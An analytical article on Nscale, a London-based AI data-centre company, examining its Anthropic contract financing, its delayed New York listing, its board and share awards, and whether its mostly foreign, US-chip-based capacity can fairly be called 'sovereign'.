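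Anthropic will receive the capacity in stages. Under one of the agreements, the rental term for each stage begins only when Anthropic accepts the machines. Nscale will therefore pay interest during construction and testing, before the rent starts. Afterwards, its income will depend on keeping the service available. Young said the rental would start in 2027, and Nscale expects to have up to 2 GW running at the campus by the first half of 2028.

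Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to obtain the financing or to bring the project into service on time. Lenders would normally lend against a contract with a large customer, but Anthropic may leave if they don't lend. They also risk Nscale finishing late and losing the contract after spending most of the money. To reduce that risk, lenders could ask for more equity, release the loan in stages or negotiate a longer deadline with Anthropic.

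If the project costs exactly $30 billion, Anthropic's payments would exceed the cost by $14.6 billion, but interest could take most of that. If Nscale borrowed the full amount and repaid an equal part of the principal at the end of each of the six years, interest would total $8.4 billion at 8 per cent, or $12.6 billion at 12 per cent. Nscale would have between $2 billion and $6.2 billion left for gas, staff, repairs and profit, before counting interest during construction. It would also keep the campus and the used chips, but six-year-old GPUs may be worth little, so much of the return may depend on finding another customer for the site.

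### The postponed listing

Nscale sent a confidential draft prospectus to the American regulator in February 2026 and published its filing in September. It planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange, reportedly at a valuation of about $35 billion, and hoped to raise about $3 billion. That would pay for only a tenth of the $30 billion Anthropic project, but listed companies can usually borrow from more lenders. If lenders wanted Nscale to provide a fifth of the project's cost as equity, the listing and the convertible notes together would just cover it.

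In October, Wheatley wrote that Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton could put the listing at risk. Later that month, Payne told staff that the listing was on schedule and that the target was $30 billion. On 10 November the Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported the postponement on 3 December. Nscale was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still change.

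Investors had suggested a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion, while Nscale's managers wanted more than $30 billion. Adding the $3.36 billion of notes to the March valuation of $14.6 billion gives about $18 billion. If the investors' range included the notes, the investors were assigning almost no value to anything Nscale had done since March, including the Anthropic contract.

Falling confidence in AI infrastructure was one reason for the gap. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two listed neoclouds, fell sharply in November, which made it harder for Nscale to ask for a high price. A report carried by 东方财富网 also attributed the gap to construction problems in Britain and Norway. This is plausible because investors would have to trust the same company to finish Monarch, a much larger project.

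Payne says the company has enough capital to stay private, but Nscale wrote in its amended prospectus, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." It had earlier said its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need more financing in 2027. Payne's claim and the prospectus can both be true if Nscale raises the money privately or builds less. It can't finish the Anthropic project with its current capital. Eastmoney reported that Justin Osofsky, the chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the listing, so Nscale is already trying to save money.

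### Who governs Nscale

Payne is chief executive, but he will not have the extra votes per share that many technology founders keep. His power over shareholder decisions will depend on how many ordinary shares he holds and whether other large shareholders support him.

Nscale has planned a share award to keep Payne until 2032. He would receive up to about 2.5 per cent of the company in stages from 2028. Forty per cent of the award depends on stock-price targets, another 40 per cent on deploying computing capacity, and the rest on other operational targets. The capacity targets reward Payne for getting data centres running, which is Nscale's main weakness, but may also encourage him to build when financing is expensive.

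Young put the award's maximum value at $350 million, which is 2.5 per cent of $14 billion, close to the March valuation. At the $35 billion valuation Nscale was reportedly seeking, the same shares would be worth $875 million. Payne's pay for 2025, including share awards, was £17.2 million (about $23 million), in a year when Nscale's revenue was $33 million.

Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, sits on Nscale's board. Aker held 9.3 per cent of Nscale in September 2025, but that stake has probably changed because Aker has since invested again and Nscale has absorbed the Narvik joint venture. Besides money, Aker brings long experience of large energy and industrial projects, which most of the better-known directors lack.

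Sheryl Sandberg, Nick Clegg and Susan Decker joined Nscale's board on 25 February 2026, according to Companies House. Sandberg was chief operating officer of Meta and helped build its advertising business. Clegg was Britain's deputy prime minister before he ran Meta's global affairs, so he knows governments and a company that spends heavily on data centres. Decker was finance chief and later president of Yahoo, which is useful experience for a company preparing to publish its accounts.

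Fidji Simo joined the board in September. She ran the Facebook app and then Instacart, the grocery-delivery company, before OpenAI hired her in 2025 to lead its applications business. Amy Banse, who joined in October, used to run Comcast's venture-capital arm and has sat on the boards of several listed companies. These appointments have given Nscale contacts among investors, governments and potential customers. The Next Web wrote in the summer that the board "now reads like a listing prospectus". Nscale also hired a firm to lobby in Washington in April, according to FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026).

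Investors who buy at the listing would have ordinary votes but not control. If Nscale sold $3 billion of shares, the buyers would own about 9 per cent of the company at a $35 billion valuation, or 17 per cent at $17.5 billion. Under English company law, holders of 5 per cent of the votes can require the directors to call a meeting, and a simple majority of votes cast can remove a director. Blocking a change to the company's constitution takes more than 25 per cent of the votes cast. New investors would therefore usually need support from Aker or other existing shareholders to remove a director or block such a change.

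Investors who buy shares in the listing would also have less information than shareholders in many large American companies. Nscale qualifies as an "emerging growth company", so it can publish two years of audited accounts instead of three and give less detail about executive pay. It does not expect to pay a dividend, so these investors would probably make money only if the share price rises. Directors and nearly all existing investors are expected to agree not to sell for 180 days after the listing. After that, they could sell far more shares than Nscale sold in the listing.

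## Is Nscale's capacity sovereign? What its leaders say and what critics answer

Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a country can rely on and control, but people disagree about what that requires. Nscale has an English parent company and a London head office, but most of its capacity is abroad, American companies have rented most of it, and it runs on American chips. Whether that capacity counts as sovereign depends on which of these facts matters most.

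### From "sovereign" to "superintelligence"

In June 2025 Payne was due to speak about Europe's AI race at an Nvidia conference in Paris. Nscale (2025) advertised the talk by asking how to build AI infrastructure "that reflects European values". The next month the British government published a plan for the country's computing capacity. In *UK Government sets the pace on compute*, Karl Havard, Nscale's chief commercial officer, quoted Payne welcoming the plan on behalf of "the only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider in the UK". "Full stack" means that one company supplies everything from the building to the software. Nscale had not yet built a data centre in Britain when Havard told a trade magazine that local control of computing was "essential to national resilience" (Verdict).

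When Nscale announced its Series B in September 2025, Payne said, "Europe needs a Hyperscaler, and Nscale is rising to the challenge." Øyvind Eriksen, Aker's chief executive, called Nscale's infrastructure "sovereign, scalable and purpose-built". Days later, when Nscale announced the advance on its Series C, Payne also spoke of "sovereign, scalable infrastructure".

Nscale's March 2026 announcement of its Series C does not use the words "sovereign" or "renewable". It quotes Payne calling the infrastructure Nscale was building "the engine of superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person. Payne expected AI to be part of "every industry, every product, and every job" within five years, and to speed up drug discovery and extend human life. Nscale also introduced Nick Clegg as a director in the announcement but did not quote him. In the same month, the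 company agreed to buy the gas-powered West Virginia campus.

Nscale kept the word "sovereign" for other audiences. At a telecoms trade show in 2026, it proposed that network operators turn their existing sites into AI data centres so that data would stay in the region (IEEE ComSoc, *Nscale pitches “Sovereign AI” to telecom operators to provide AI-as-a-service (AIaaS)*). When it filed for the New York listing, it still presented its British roots as an advantage in Europe, according to Koopman (2026) in *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*. A source close to the company told her: "We're a London company, but we also want to be a global company." Nscale now sells sovereignty to customers who want it, though Anthropic has little use for it in West Virginia.

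### Why the government backed Nscale

In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the government wrote that "we must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and called for "UK national champions". According to Computer Weekly, it described Nscale as "one of the UK's leading AI companies" on the day it published the plan, and as one of its "home-grown success stories" two days later. Nscale was then about eight months old and had promised to invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years. In September, two government press releases called it "British firm Nscale".

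Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave his reasons that month, saying that Nscale was attracting foreign expertise and investment and building infrastructure that Britain needed to "compete internationally, drive growth, and create jobs". A data centre rented to Microsoft could do all of this, but it would not make Britain an "AI maker". Nscale's largest customers use its machines to run their own models, so Nscale could succeed even if Britain had no leading AI developer.

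The government has since rejected the Guardian's description of the promised data centres as "phantom investments", the trade magazine Capacity reported. But the action plan's figure of £14 billion in private commitments came from the companies themselves, according to The Next Web (2026). The technology department set aside £500 million for a sovereign AI fund, due to start in April 2026, to develop hardware and data capabilities in Britain.

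Ministers no longer have to rely on Nscale for new data centres. The number of AI cloud companies planning to install equipment in Britain doubled in a year, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, expects to have 65 MW in Britain in 2027, more than four times what Nscale plans with BT. A foreign company may therefore add more computing capacity in Britain than Nscale.

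### Five meanings of "sovereign"

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, measures sovereignty by how much AI computing a country has on its territory and by the nationality of the data centres' owners and chip suppliers. For Nscale, it also matters whose law applies and who may use the machines.

#### Where the machines stand

In 2025 most of Nscale's operating data-centre capacity was in Norway, and its largest planned site is in the United States. Stargate UK is paused and the Loughton site has no grid power, so Nscale's firmest British plan is for up to 14 MW at three BT sites, about 1 per cent of its operating and contracted capacity. It is unclear how much of its operating capacity, if any, is in Britain.

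Nscale's claim to be sovereign is stronger if "sovereign" means European. Besides the Norwegian sites, it has a project for Microsoft in Portugal, which Wheatley reported was still believed to be on track in October. Norway is outside the European Union but applies EU data-protection rules, which helps European customers who want to keep their data under those rules, but British ministers have no authority over a data centre in Narvik.

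#### Whose law applies

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft's customers at Narvik are therefore exposed to US law even though the data centre is in Norway. The same would have been true of Stargate UK, which OpenAI, also an American company, promoted for uses "where jurisdiction matters".

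Technical measures can reduce the exposure. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), describes a Microsoft service in which customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud, so the company cannot read the data there. In France, Microsoft has gone further and supplied its technology to Bleu, a joint venture of French companies that runs the cloud itself and controls access to the data. This arrangement is meant to block American requests for the data.

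At Narvik, Nscale supplies the machines and Microsoft runs the cloud on them, which is the reverse of the arrangement at Bleu. Nscale's being British does little to protect data that Microsoft, an American company, controls. Nscale could offer more protection where it runs the cloud service itself. But it owns American businesses and plans to list in New York, so an American court might claim authority over Nscale too.

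#### Who owns and directs the company

A source told Koopman that Nscale's parent is English and would remain so after the listing. That gives British ministers some power, because they can review and block takeovers in sensitive industries on national-security grounds.

No British shareholder is known to control Nscale. In July 2026 Nscale's lobbyists told the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2026) in Washington that a subsidiary of Aker held 22.68 per cent. Shareholders with more than 25 per cent of the votes cast can block a change to the company's constitution. If all of Aker's shares carry votes, it could do this alone whenever shareholders cast less than about 90 per cent of the possible votes. New shares issued at the listing would reduce Aker's share of the votes.

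When Computer Weekly checked in 2025, four of Nscale's seven directors lived in the United States, two in Britain and one in Australia. Payne was the only director registered as having significant control. Clegg has since joined the board, but so have several Americans.

#### Who may use the capacity

Microsoft and Anthropic have reserved most of Nscale's contracted capacity, and nobody else can use it without their agreement. Nscale is not publicly known to have reserved any capacity for British public bodies. Stargate UK was meant to serve some of them, but only as customers of OpenAI, which could pause the project without the government's consent.

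Nscale also planned to install 4,600 GPUs for Nvidia's cloud service, partly for developers in Britain, according to Fierce Network's *Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI launch Stargate UK project*. The GPUs would need about 10 MW at Loughton's rate of 2.2 kilowatts each. Smaller British users could then rent Nscale's GPUs, but they would not be guaranteed a share of them. It is unclear whether any of these GPUs are running.

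#### Who supplies the chips

The US government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Kazakhstan, where American export controls delayed the country's first supercomputer. Britain is a close ally, so it is much less likely to face a similar restriction. If it did, the chips already installed would keep working, but Nscale would struggle to get replacements and new models.

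Changing supplier would not solve the problem, because Nvidia's main rivals, AMD and Intel, are also American. Customers would have to rewrite much of their software too. This dependence on American chips is a good reason to doubt any company that promises full independence, but nearly every large AI data centre in Europe shares it, so it is a weak reason to single out Nscale.

### The criticism and the reply

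Computer Weekly questioned whether Nscale was "home-grown". It pointed to the company's directors living abroad, its data centres in Norway and Arkon Energy's origins in Australia, and found a 2024 profile that described Nscale as Norwegian. Prescott (2025) wrote in *We need overseas AI expertise — but must manage the risks too* that Nscale "puts a British face" on foreign capital. These objections about location and ownership count against calling Nscale a British champion, but they do not show that its Norwegian data centres are unsuitable for European customers.

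Nscale's customers also make the "sovereign" label awkward. The Next Web's *BT, Nscale and Nvidia announce UK sovereign AI partnership* presented Nscale as a British alternative to the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Yet Microsoft is one of Nscale's two main customers and uses Nscale's data centres to expand its own cloud in Europe.

Meinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry. Products sold as sovereign often gave countries more control over their data while making them more dependent on American technology, which critics call "sovereignty washing". Nvidia, which has done much to popularise the idea that every country needs its own AI, reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI. The criticism of sovereignty washing is strongest on chips and law. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite OpenAI's decision to shelve Stargate UK, which is relevant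 to access because it showed that a foreign company could halt a project meant to give Britain its own capacity.

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that having a local data centre with a local operator is better than having neither. No country can be fully self-sufficient in AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, so independence is an unrealistic standard. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, attach conditions to planning permission, and in an emergency pass a law to take over some of the capacity, none of which it can do to a data centre in Texas. The local operator's staff also learn how to build and run large clusters, which they could later do for another customer or for the state.

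Narvik supports part of this argument, because Microsoft took OpenAI's place there. A country with its own data centres can lose a foreign customer and still keep the buildings. Meinhardt and colleagues themselves come close to this view when they advise governments to seek more choice without giving up access to the best technology.

But the argument depends on having data centres in the country, so it is stronger for Norway than for Britain. So far, Britain has mostly gained Nscale's head office. Koopman says the company has created between 400 and 500 British jobs. These employees pay income tax in Britain, but Nscale probably owes little corporation tax while it is losing money. The company hopes its British staff will build and run data centres for customers around the world, which would make AI infrastructure an export. That could help the economy, but a data centre run from London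 for an American customer would not give Britain any computing to rely on.

The BT project fits the word "sovereign" better than anything else Nscale plans in Britain because it would combine British sites, a British network and an operator registered in England. Jon James, who runs BT's business division, said digital sovereignty lets British organisations use leading technology "while maintaining resilience and control", Capacity reported. This definition allows for foreign chips. At Loughton's ratio of GPUs per megawatt, 14 MW would power about 6,000 GPUs, enough to run models for many organisations but far too few to train one that could compete with the best.

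### The Trusted Tech Alliance and AI safety

Nscale has also joined a group whose members think a supplier's nationality should matter less. On 14 February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference, it became a founding member of the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026). The launch announcement listed 15 companies, including Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Nokia and SAP. Cyber Daily's *Matter of trust* (2026) also listed the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, for a total of 16.

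Members agree to five principles:

- transparent corporate governance and ethical conduct
- operational transparency, secure development and independent assessment
- strong oversight of security and the supply chain
- an open, cooperative and resilient digital ecosystem
- respect for the rule of law and data protection

Nscale has promised to manage its technology securely throughout its life and to put binding security and quality terms in its supplier contracts. The group's founders called their practices "verifiable" but did not say in the announcement who would check them or what would happen to a member that failed to follow them.

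The principles could make Nscale a more reliable supplier, but they do not address most of the doubts about sovereignty. They do not reserve capacity for any government or protect Nscale from export controls. A promise to respect the rule of law could mean obeying an American order for data. The principles also weaken Nscale's sales pitch, because being British is less of an advantage if customers should judge suppliers by their conduct "regardless of a supplier's nationality".

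Payne nevertheless used the launch to promote "our sovereign AI infrastructure". He said customers must know where their data is, how it is protected and "who governs the systems powering their AI". This definition covers location, security and control, but not where the chips come from or who gets to use them.

He was talking about security, meaning the protection of data and machines. AI safety also covers the harm that AI systems themselves might do, for instance by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's Sarah Heck said in the same announcement that widely used models must be "safe, reliable, trustworthy and transparently developed". Payne did not discuss the safety of models there, or a month later when he spoke of superintelligence. No statement on the subject by Nscale's other leaders has come to light either. Nscale does not develop frontier models, but it decides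 who may rent its chips and on what terms, so it has some influence over how those chips are used.
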